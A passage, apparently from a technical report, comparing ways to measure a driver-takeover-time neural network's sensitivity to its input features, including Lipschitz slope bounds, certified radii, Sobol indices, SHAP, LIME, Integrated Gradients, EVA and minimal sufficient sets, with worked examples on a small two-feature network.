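The number of boxes is manageable with two features but grows exponentially as features are added. Covering a region with n sides of length 1 takes ⌈1/(2r)⌉ⁿ boxes of radius r, where the brackets mean rounding up. In one of the paper's two-feature examples, cutting the radius from 0.1 to 0.0125 raised the number of boxes from 25 to 1,600 and the run time from 0.044 to 0.251 seconds. For the 25 features of the takeover-time predictor, a radius of 0.1 would require 5²⁵ boxes, about 3 × 10¹⁷. At a million boxes per second, the computation would take more than 9,000 years. If only one feature may move, five boxes of that radius are enough.

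### Slopes and the Lipschitz constant

The engineer has to recalculate maximum sensitivity for every radius, but can use a bound on the slope for a perturbation of any size within the region because that bound is a rate.

The partial derivative ∂m/∂xi is the slope of the margin when only feature i changes, and the gradient lists these slopes for all the features. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian, a table with one column for each feature. The takeover-time predictor's Jacobian has 5 rows and 25 columns.

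Standard software calculates the Jacobian at a single input almost instantly, but a guarantee needs the steepest slope anywhere in the region. For example, the gradient of the small network's margin at (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, 0), which does not reflect the bend in x2.

The Lipschitz constant L captures this. It is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The global constant covers all possible inputs. A local constant covers only those in a chosen region, and can be much smaller. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard link to slopes: for a smooth function with one output, on a region without gaps or dents, L is the greatest length that the gradient reaches. On a straight path from x to y, the output can't change faster than the steepest slope along the way.

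ReLU networks aren't smooth, but Jordan and Dimakis prove a matching result for them, including those with several outputs. At a bend, where there is no single slope, they consider the slopes of the adjoining pieces and everything in between. Software can compute the wrong slope at such points. In their example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, and therefore gets a slope of 2 at x = 0. Almost every choice of weights gives a network without this problem.

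L depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For the Euclidean norm, the gradient's length is also Euclidean. Under the infinity norm, every feature can move by the full amount at once, so the gradient's length is the sum of the absolute slopes. Where both neurons of the small network are active, the slopes are −1 and −3, so L is √10 ≈ 3.16 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the infinity norm.

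### How hard the exact constant is to find

A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so one could find L by listing the pieces and comparing their slopes. With d features and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of pieces can grow like n to the power h × d. Researchers have known since 2018 that finding the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) shows that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better than going through the pieces. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems.

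For a network with three hidden layers, like the takeover-time predictor, the exponent is 75 if all 25 features may move but 3 if only one may. Froese and colleagues prove that the worst-case difficulty also rises with the number of layers, even when the number of features stays fixed.

Approximation is also hard. Under the same hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Fast methods can still produce valid upper bounds, but for some networks those bounds may be far above the true value.

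### Methods for bounding the slope

The oldest bound multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A layer's norm is the most by which its weights can stretch a change in its inputs, and ReLU never stretches a change. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, so the product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the network's constant. Activation functions with a constant below 1 reduce this bound. Luo and colleagues correct one earlier paper's constant for the logistic function from 1 to 1/4. In a network with three layers of logistic neurons, that error alone would make the bound 64 times too large.

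For the small network, the product is √10, which is exact. Usually it is far too large, because it assumes that the changes coming out of one layer are always the kind that the next layer stretches most. A function with one input is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This function rises with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, so L is 1. But each of its two layers has a Euclidean norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

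LipSDP, a method from 2019, can remove this kind of slack. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restate it and build on it. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two inputs to the function above differ by d, and as a result the outputs of its two neurons differ by u and v. Both u and v must then lie between 0 and d, so u(d − u) and v(d − v) can't be negative. The change in y is u − v, and

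d² − (u − v)² = (d − u − v)² + 2u(d − u) + 2v(d − v)

No term on the right can be negative, so u − v is never larger in size than d. This proves that L is at most 1. The hard part is choosing the multipliers for the neurons' terms, which are both 2 here. For a whole network, LipSDP uses a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with good solvers, to look for the multipliers that prove the smallest L. The result is a guaranteed bound for the Euclidean norm over all inputs.

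Another approach bounds each entry of the Jacobian within a region. It starts with the range of sums each neuron can receive there. A neuron whose sum stays positive has a slope of 1, one whose sum stays negative has a slope of 0, and one that can switch has a slope from 0 to 1. Multiplying the weights and these ranges through the layers gives lower and upper bounds for every entry. In the small network, if both features move by up to 0.25, the slope in x1 is exactly −1 and the slope in x2 is between −3 and 0. If they move by up to 0.15, the second neuron can't switch, and the slope in x2 is exactly 0.

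Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe Fast-Lip and RecurJac as methods that bound the Jacobian layer by layer in this way. In 2022, Shi and colleagues added branch-and-bound, which splits the uncertain neurons into cases, as verifiers do. According to Han and Kim, this comes close to the exact constant and works on fairly large networks.

Jordan and Dimakis' LipMIP computes the constant exactly. It assigns each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Linear constraints on these variables describe both the network's output and its slopes. A mixed-integer solver, which handles problems that mix whole numbers and fractions, then searches for the steepest slope. The search may take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values gives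 LipLP, which is much faster but produces a looser bound.

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of the other methods on two sets of networks. The networks in the first set each had 60 hidden neurons and told handwritten 1s from 7s. For these, they bounded the slope within an infinity-norm distance of 0.1. The networks in the second set each had 10 features and 70 hidden neurons and used synthetic data. For these, they bounded the slope over a region with sides of length 1.

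| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope at random inputs | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate, no guarantee | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69.2 s | 0% | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
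| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

CLEVER samples slopes at random inputs and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest slope. A safety argument can't rely on this estimate. On the digits it was 37% too low, which would make a certificate based on it about 59% too generous. On the synthetic data it was too high, so a user can't just add a correction.

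None of the fast upper bounds was best in both tests. LipSDP did relatively badly on the digits, probably because its bound covers all inputs and so doesn't get tighter when the region is small. It also works in the Euclidean norm, while the comparison used other norms. Since all these upper bounds are valid, an engineer can run several and keep the smallest. This may be unnecessary for the takeover-time predictor, which has fewer hidden neurons than either set of test networks. LipMIP could probably find its exact constant for a moderate region in a few minutes.

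### From a slope to a certified radius

A slope bound and a margin together give a distance within which the class can't change. Suppose L bounds the slope of the margin m for all inputs within a distance R of x. A perturbation p of size up to R lowers the margin by at most L·‖p‖, so

m(x + p) ≥ m(x) − L·‖p‖

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖p‖ is less than m(x)/L. The certified radius is therefore

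r = min(R, m(x)/L)

The limit R is needed because the slope may be steeper outside the region. With several rival classes, the engineer calculates r for each one and keeps the smallest. If L bounds the Euclidean movement of the whole list of scores instead of one margin, the formula uses √2·L in place of L, because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the list.

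The same argument works for a single feature. When only feature i moves, only column i of the Jacobian matters, since the other columns describe features that stay still. If Li is the steepest slope of the margin in that feature, the class can't change until the feature has moved by m(x)/Li. Interval methods bound every column in one run. For LipSDP, Xu and Sivaranjani prove that one can keep only the chosen features' first-layer weights and leave the rest of the condition unchanged.

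In the small network, the slopes over the unit square are at most 1 in x1 and 3 in x2. The margin at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, so the certified radius for x1 is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which equals its exact δ. For x2 it is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167, less than half the exact δ of 0.367, because the calculation uses a slope of 3 for the whole path although the first 0.2 of it is flat. The certified radii still rank the features correctly, with x2 as the more sensitive.

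A smaller region only slightly improves the result for x2. If x2 moves by at most 0.2, its slope is zero and the certificate covers the full 0.2. Any larger region includes the steep part and brings the result back to 0.167. If both features may move at once, the bound in the infinity norm is 0.5/4 = 0.125, but the class doesn't change until both have risen by 0.275.

Single-feature slope bounds have one clear advantage over single-feature values of δ: they can be added up. If the error in feature i is at most ei, and these errors keep the input inside the region, the class can't change as long as

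L1·e1 + L2·e2 + … + Ln·en < m(x)

In the small network, errors of 0.2 in x1 and 0.09 in x2 use up 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.47 of the margin of 0.5, so they are safe together. The values of δ can't be used to check combined errors in this way, because in the same network either feature can safely rise by 0.3 alone, but not both together. With 25 sensors of different quality, an engineer could use such a sum to decide which sensors are worth improving.

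### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

LipSDP puts all the layers into one optimisation problem, which becomes very slow for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split it into a chain of small problems, and also use information about the region, which LipSDP ignores. Their method goes through the network as follows:

1. Bound how far the sum entering each neuron of the layer can move within the region.
2. Use these ranges to narrow the limits on each neuron's slope. A ReLU that can't switch, for instance, has a slope of exactly 0 or 1.
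3. Choose the layer's multipliers by solving a small problem that involves only the weights of this layer and the next.
4. Summarise the result in a matrix, and use that matrix when repeating these steps for the next layer.

The final matrix gives the bound on L. The method has three variants. Acc chooses a separate multiplier for every neuron, Fast uses one per layer, and CF replaces the optimisation in step 3 with a formula. All three give guaranteed upper bounds, and their run time grows linearly with the number of layers.

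Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the bounds tighten as the region shrinks, using a randomly generated network with 5 layers and 128 neurons per layer. The slope at the region's centre was 0.235, so the true L, and any valid bound on it, must be at least that. The product of the layer norms was 67.

| Radius of the region | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
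| 1/5 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

Acc and Fast reach the lowest possible value, but CF's bound is still more than 40 times too high. With 30 layers, the change is far more abrupt. The product of the norms is about 3 × 10¹⁰, and Acc's bound falls from about 85,000 at a radius of 1/5 to 0.009 at 1/25, probably because few neurons can still switch in the smaller region.

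However, the method's bounds aren't always tighter than LipSDP's. Xu and Sivaranjani also compared the two on 20 smaller random networks, using a region of radius 1. In 11 of them, Acc's local bound was looser than LipSDP's global bound, even though the true local constant cannot exceed the global one. With 15 layers of 10 neurons, for example, Acc gave 35.0 and LipSDP 8.3. Choosing the multipliers layer by layer evidently can produce a looser bound than solving for them all together. In other cases Acc's bound was much tighter, at 0.002 against 7.9 for 25 layers of 60 neurons.

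| Network | LipSDP | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 neurons | 1.5 s | 4.4 s | 3.2 s | 0.01 s |
| 25 layers of 60 neurons | 417 s | 36 s | 34 s | 0.3 s |
| 70 layers of 120 neurons | 1,604 s, split into parts | 1,431 s | 352 s | 3.4 s |

The takeover-time predictor is closest in size to the first of these networks, for which LipSDP was faster than Acc. The new method's speed is therefore of little use for the predictor, though its local bounds may still be useful.

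Some of the largest gains come from random networks whose output barely depends on the input. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, Acc's bound was about nine million times tighter than LipSDP's, but it was only 0.00005, so the network was almost constant across the region. Trained networks are a better test, and Xu and Sivaranjani trained two to recognise handwritten digits, one with a penalty on steep slopes. For the penalised network, the product of the norms gave a bound of 236. The Fast variant lowered this to about 60 at a radius of 1/2 and to between 5 and 10 at 1/256.

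They then calculated certified radii for 20 test images, trying eight region sizes for each and keeping the best result. For one image with a margin of about 0.97, some of the steps were:

| Radius of the region, R | Slope bound, L | m/(√2·L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60.0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1/32 | 47.5 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1/64 | 34.9 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 1/128 | 14.3 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

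A large region has a high slope bound, while in a small one R itself limits the certified radius, so the best choice lies in between. The average certified radius was 0.012, about six times the radius that the product of the norms would give.

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a Euclidean radius of 0.012 is about a 1% change in the brightness of one pixel. The researchers also attacked the penalised network by searching for harmful perturbations, and at a radius of 0.5 its failure rate was only 4.25%. For most images, the smallest harmful change may therefore be much larger than the certified radii, although an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. The network without the penalty had larger slope bounds and a higher failure rate of 9.65%. This fits the idea that gentler slopes make a network more robust, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence for it.

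## The view that sensitivity is a feature's average influence

Both δ and the Lipschitz constant describe worst cases, so a single unusual input can determine either of them, even if no driver ever produces it. Other methods average a feature's influence over many inputs, usually ones like those in the data. On this view, a network is sensitive to a feature if the feature accounts for much of the variation in the output.

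An average shows what a network normally relies on, which a high accuracy can hide. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words that influenced one of its predictions included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set and would probably have done much worse on other texts.

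Averages are also quick to estimate, because this takes only a sample of inputs and no verifier. The sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, however many features there are. Ribeiro's team used 5,000 runs of a model with 1,000 decision trees to explain one of its predictions, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. The takeover-time predictor is so small that a computer can run it a million times in seconds.

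### Averaging slopes and deviations

In 1994, Jacek Zurada and colleagues used average slopes to find inputs that a network could do without. They calculated the slope of the output in each input for every training example, combined the results, and dropped the inputs that scored far below the rest. Xiaoqin Zeng and Daniel Yeung, in papers from 2001 and 2003, instead averaged the movement of the output:

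s = E‖F(x + p) − F(x)‖

The E stands for an average, here over inputs x and perturbations p. Their definition also allows for errors in the network's weights.

Derivative-based global measures are a later form of Zurada's idea. The most common one averages the squared slope over all inputs:

νi = E[(∂m/∂xi)²]

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that a small random error in a feature gives the output a variance proportional to the squared slope. νi is therefore a rough measure of how much sensor noise reaches the output on average.

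The type of average can change how features rank. In the small network introduced earlier, m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7), if x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the slope in x1 is always −1, while the slope in x2 is −3 for 30% of inputs and 0 for the rest. x1 therefore ranks first by average absolute slope (1 versus 0.9), but x2 ranks first by average squared slope (2.7 versus 1).

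Slopes also depend on the units. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) shows that multiplying the inputs by a constant divides the length of the gradient by the same constant. Recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour would cut its νi by a factor of about 2.6 without changing the predictions. Standardised units remove this problem but tie the result to the spread of the data. If a feature barely varied in the simulator, one standardised unit is a small physical change, and the feature may change by many units in real traffic.

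### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, cover a feature's whole range by dividing up the variance of the output. The first-order index of feature i is

Si = Var(E[m | xi]) / Var(m)

where E[m | xi] is the average margin for a given value of feature i while the other features vary. Si is the share of the variance that feature i explains by itself. The total index also includes the feature's interactions with others:

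Ti = E[Var(m | all features except xi)] / Var(m)

The total index Ti is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is known. If the features are independent, Ti is at least as large as Si, and the gap between them is due to interactions. The product x1·x2, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, is an extreme case. The average output is zero whatever the value of either feature alone, so both first-order indices are 0, but both total indices are 1.

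The usual sampling scheme estimates all the indices with N × (n + 2) runs of the network. For the takeover-time predictor, N = 10,000 would take 270,000 runs. Slopes can provide a quick check beforehand. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Ti is at most νi / (π²·Var(m)), so a feature with a tiny νi can't have a large total index.

In the small network, the x1 term has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and the x2 term has a variance of about 0.063. The two terms don't interact, so x1 accounts for 57% of the variance and x2 for 43%. This measure ranks x1 first, whereas δ at (0.5, 0.5) ranked x2 first.

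Both rankings are right because they measure different things. The Sobol indices cover all inputs in the square, and for 70% of them a small change in x2 has no effect. δ measures the shortest distance from one input to a change of class, and the steep section makes that distance shorter along x2. An engineer can use the indices to see which feature usually affects the margin most, and δ to see how accurate a sensor has to be for this driver.

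The choice of output also contributes to the disagreement, because the margin can vary a lot without changing the class. One can instead calculate the indices for the class, coded as 1 for "fast" and 0 for "slow". The network predicts "fast" for 13.5% of the inputs.

| Index | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, first-order and total | 57% | 43% |
| Class, first-order | 8% | 54% |
| Class, total | 46% | 92% |

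The feature x2 has by far the most influence on the predicted class, since the prediction is almost never "fast" unless x2 is above 0.7. Interactions account for the remaining 39% of the variance, because x1 affects the class only when x2 is high.

### SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

The best-known attribution methods score each feature's contribution to a single prediction. To rank features overall, users often average the absolute values of these scores over many predictions. But each score is itself an average and depends on what the method compares the input with.

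Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This averages the effect of learning feature i over every order in which one could learn the features. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so SHAP needs a background data set to define that average. With 25 features, an exact calculation involves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, sets, and most software only estimates the scores.

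Safe-SCAD's report calls SHAP a white-box method, meaning it needs access to the network's internals. That is true of the Deep SHAP variant, which passes scores backwards through the layers, but the Kernel SHAP variant only needs to run the model on chosen inputs, so it works on a black box.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro's team used on the newsgroup posts, is black-box by design. It fits a simple model g to the network f near the input by minimising

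Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is a sampled input, z′ is a simplified version of it, π(z) gives more weight to samples close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard software does with tables of numbers:

1. Divide each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the training data.
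2. Create new inputs by picking a bin at random for each feature, then a value within that bin.
3. Replace each feature by 1 if it is in the same bin as in the original input, and by 0 otherwise.
4. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to samples that share more bins with the original. Its coefficients are the scores.

If the features' effects are additive, a feature's score is the average output in its own bin minus the average output in the other three bins. As *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes, the bins remove the obvious link between the score and the network's slope.

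Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging the slope along the path from the baseline x′ to the input x can detect an effect that the slope at the input misses. For example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1 at x = 2. The slope at x = 2 is zero, but the feature's score is 1. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 slope calculations. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline where the model's output is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. The takeover-time predictor has no such obvious baseline, because setting every standardised feature to zero describes an average driver,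 whose predicted takeover time is not near zero.

For the input (0.5, 0.5), the small network shows how much depends on the comparison:

| Method | Compared with | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | independent, uniform inputs | 0 | +0.135 |
| LIME | the other three bins | about +0.17 | about +0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.9 |

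SHAP gives x1 no credit because x1 is at its average value, 0.5, although raising it by 0.5 changes the class. Moving the baseline for Integrated Gradients reverses the ranking. LIME's score for x1 drops from about +0.17 to −0.17 if x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.51, because 0.51 is in the next bin. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so it can change completely at a bin boundary.

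Integrated Gradients can also be unstable, even though it has no bins. Myana's team cites earlier work in which invisible changes to an image greatly altered its pixels' scores without changing its predicted class. The team's variant limits how strongly the weights react to irregular slopes. On average, it was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method they tested and ranked the pixels about as well.

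Mathematical conditions haven't settled which method is best. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP's formula is the only additive one that satisfies three reasonable conditions, but the result depends on how v(S) is defined. Sundararajan and colleagues also made uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four new sets of conditions. The two approaches can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, min(x1, x2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, while a Shapley method gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

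### Correlated features

Average influence is harder to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose an eye tracker records the diameters of both pupils, which are always equal, and a network outputs the left one. Both features have a first-order Sobol index of 100%, since the output can be computed from either. Yet both total indices are zero, because once one diameter is known, the other adds no information. Someone who dropped every feature with a total index of zero would drop both and lose all the information about the output.

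SHAP has a similar problem. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) so that the unknown features take values consistent with the known ones. This definition gives each pupil half the credit, although the network ignores the right one. Such averages are hard to calculate, so common implementations assume the features are independent. The left pupil then gets all the credit, but only because the software runs the network on drivers with one wide pupil and one narrow one. The training data contains no such drivers, so a real network's output for them may be meaningless.

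LIME also samples each feature independently. Sundararajan's team suspected that mixtures of input and baseline that were very unlike the training data could distort Shapley scores. Points on the straight line from baseline to input that Integrated Gradients uses may also be unrealistic.

Whether to change one feature alone or several together depends on what causes the change. If one sensor fails, only its reading changes, so it makes sense to change that feature alone. If the light dims, both pupils widen, so changing the diameter of only one tests a case that doesn't happen.

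### Averages and safety proofs

Xiang and colleagues reject average sensitivity for safety verification because it isn't sound. For example, suppose each feature of the small network's input (0.5, 0.5) has an independent error, uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. The margin moves by about 0.16 on average, less than a third of the 0.5 needed to change the class. An engineer who used this average as a limit would approve the prediction, even though errors of 0.3 in both features change it to "fast". A larger sample would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

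The opposite complaint is that a proof can cover inputs that never occur. If every feature can vary freely, the region may include a sharp turn at full speed, which the car's controls would prevent. If the class changes only there, the network may fail a robustness check for a reason irrelevant to real driving. The engineer might then reject a good network or pay for a better sensor that makes no difference.

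This is a good argument against choosing the region carelessly, but a weaker one against proofs. Verifiers accept linear constraints that link features, so the engineer can exclude many impossible combinations and check the rest. Improbable inputs can still matter. In the small example, 1 in 216 of the permitted errors changes the class, which is rare in a test but far too common for an alarm in thousands of cars. Rare failures are also hard to rule out with data. Even if all 765 takeover requests in the simulator experiment had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been about 0.4%. That figure treats the requests as independent, but they came from only 17 people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

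### EVA

Some researchers have tried to combine attribution with verified bounds. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, introduced EVA, which scores a feature by how much it contributes to the worst case. They first define the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any rival class c′ can gain over the predicted class c within a region B of perturbations:

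AO(B) = max { fc′(x + p) − fc(x + p) : p in B, c′ ≠ c }

This is the lowest margin in the region with its sign reversed. A verifier's bounds on the scores give an upper limit on it, written AO⁺. The importance of a group of features u is the drop in this limit when those features can't change:

EVA(u) = AO⁺(B) − AO⁺(B with u held fixed)

Unlike δ, EVA takes interactions into account, because the other features can still change. It also depends on the size of the region. In the small network at (0.5, 0.5), with exact bounds and changes up to 0.25, EVA is 0.25 for x1 and 0.15 for x2. With changes up to 0.4, it is 0.4 for x1 and 0.6 for x2, which reverses the order.

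The researchers tested EVA on images, scoring the cells of a grid instead of single pixels. Deletion measures how fast the class's score falls as one removes the most important parts, so lower is better. Insertion measures how fast it rises as one adds them, and fidelity measures how well the importance scores match the actual effects of removal. These are the results on handwritten digits:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Fidelity | Time |
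|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 1.3 s |
| EVA with random samples instead of bounds | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 14.4 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.108 | 1.8 s |
| Greedy-AS, based on adversarial attacks | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 335 s |

EVA was also the best of eleven methods on some measures for small colour photographs, but the version with random samples had higher fidelity, 0.397 against 0.352. The verified bounds therefore don't always produce better explanations, though computing them was more than ten times as fast as sampling on both data sets.

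Fel and colleagues also conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations. Their tightest method had the best results, but the second-loosest was slightly worse than the loosest on all four measures. For large photographs, calculating the bounds through the whole network required too much computation. The researchers instead estimated the range of a late layer by sampling and used verified bounds only from there on, so the guarantee no longer holds.

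Even without this shortcut, a value of AO⁺(B) below zero guarantees only that no perturbation in the region changes the class. An EVA score is the difference between two upper limits, which may be too high by different amounts, so both the score and the feature's rank can be too high or too low.

### Verified SHAP

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use a verifier's methods to put guaranteed bounds on SHAP scores. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, works on sets of known features:

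1. Put all possible sets into one group.
2. Calculate lower and upper bounds on v(S) that hold for every set in the group.
3. Combine these bounds, using the total Shapley weight of each group, into bounds on every feature's score.
4. Split the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty into sets that include a chosen feature and sets that don't, and repeat from step 2.

If the bounds for a group meet, the algorithm doesn't need to split that group further. For a linear model, the bounds on a feature's contribution meet at the first step. Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, the algorithm can often finish without checking every set.

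The researchers tested VeriSHAP on ten inputs from each of several data sets, with 100 background examples. With 25 features, the same number as the takeover-time predictor, exact scores took a median of 316 seconds on one graphics processor. Bounds within 10% of the network's output took 81 seconds. The standard exact method, which tries every set of features, was faster on small problems but ran out of memory above about a million sets, or 20 features. With 60 features, VeriSHAP reached the 10% level in 13 seconds, but it failed to find tight bounds for three data sets with fewer features. Run time therefore doesn't depend only on the number of features, and exact scores for the predictor could take more or less than 316 seconds.

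These bounds guarantee that the average is correct, but they don't bound the worst case. In the small network, the exact SHAP score of x1 at (0.5, 0.5) is zero, yet raising x1 to 1 changes the class.

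## The view that features must be tested in groups

Most of the measures so far give each feature its own number, but several sensors can be wrong at once. In the small network, m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7), raising both features of the input (0.5, 0.5) by 0.3 changes the class, but raising only one of them by 0.3 does not. If both rise by t, the margin is 1.1 − 4t once x2 has passed 0.7, so the joint δ is 0.275. An engineer couldn't work out this value from the single-feature values alone, which are 0.5 and about 0.367.

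Adding up each feature's effect on the margin gives the right answer here only because the two features don't interact. In a network with several layers, features usually do interact, so changing one can alter how much another matters. A fourth view is therefore that sensitivity is a property of groups of features, and that testing a group means changing its members together.

Testing every group of features is difficult because 25 features can form more than 33 million groups. Considering which features share hardware narrows the choice. For instance, if the eye-tracking glasses slipped, several of the takeover-time predictor's eye-tracking features would probably go wrong together. The predictor's three groups of inputs have only seven combinations, so each can be checked.

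### Changing one factor at a time

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric case against single-factor tests in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, restate it. Suppose the permitted inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and an analyst starts at the centre and moves one feature at a time by up to ½ in either direction. The points tested form a cross whose arms touch the faces of the cube but never come near its corners. The whole cross fits inside a ball of radius ½, and with n features that ball fills this share of the cube:

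π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ·Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Features | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 25 | 0.0000000029%, or about 1 part in 35 billion |

Even these shares overstate the method's coverage. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) describes the ten-feature figure as a very generous upper bound, because the cross is only a tiny part of the ball.

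A large unexplored volume doesn't prove that anything surprising happens there. Saltelli and colleagues exempt models that are proven to be linear, since single-factor tests fully describe their behavior. For other models, such tests can't detect interactions, however many points the analyst tries along each arm. A verifier's 25 single-feature proofs can't detect them either, because they cover every point on the arms but nothing in between. By the same calculation, with 25 features, a certified guarantee for Euclidean changes up to r covers only 1 part in 35 billion of the box in which each feature may move by up to r.

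Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers still change one factor at a time. One of these is a real advantage of the method. If only one factor changed, it must have caused any change in the output. A failed local robustness test doesn't identify the cause in this way.

### Sufficient sets

A sufficient set recovers some of that information. It is a set A of features such that, if they keep their values, the others can't change the class:

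class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with x′i = xi for i in A and |x′j − xj| ≤ ε for j not in A.

Two earlier definitions are special cases of sufficiency. If the empty set is sufficient, the network is locally robust up to ε. If the set of all features except i is sufficient, the class is insensitive to feature i up to ε.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) look for minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. Such a set is an abductive explanation of the prediction. The features outside the set need not stay close to x. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses a definition in which each of them may take any value between a stated lower and upper limit.

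For the input (0.5, 0.5), the minimal sets of the small network depend on ε as follows.

| Permitted change ε | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| below 0.275 | the empty set |
| 0.275 to 0.367 | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.367 to 0.5 | {x2} |
| 0.5 or more | {x1, x2} |

In the second row, a perfect sensor for either feature would protect the prediction, so the engineer can choose between them, but in the third row only a perfect sensor for x2 would protect it. No real sensor is perfect, so a safety argument would also have to let the features in A vary within a small range.

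### The deletion algorithm

To find a minimal set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with every feature fixed and try to free them one after another:

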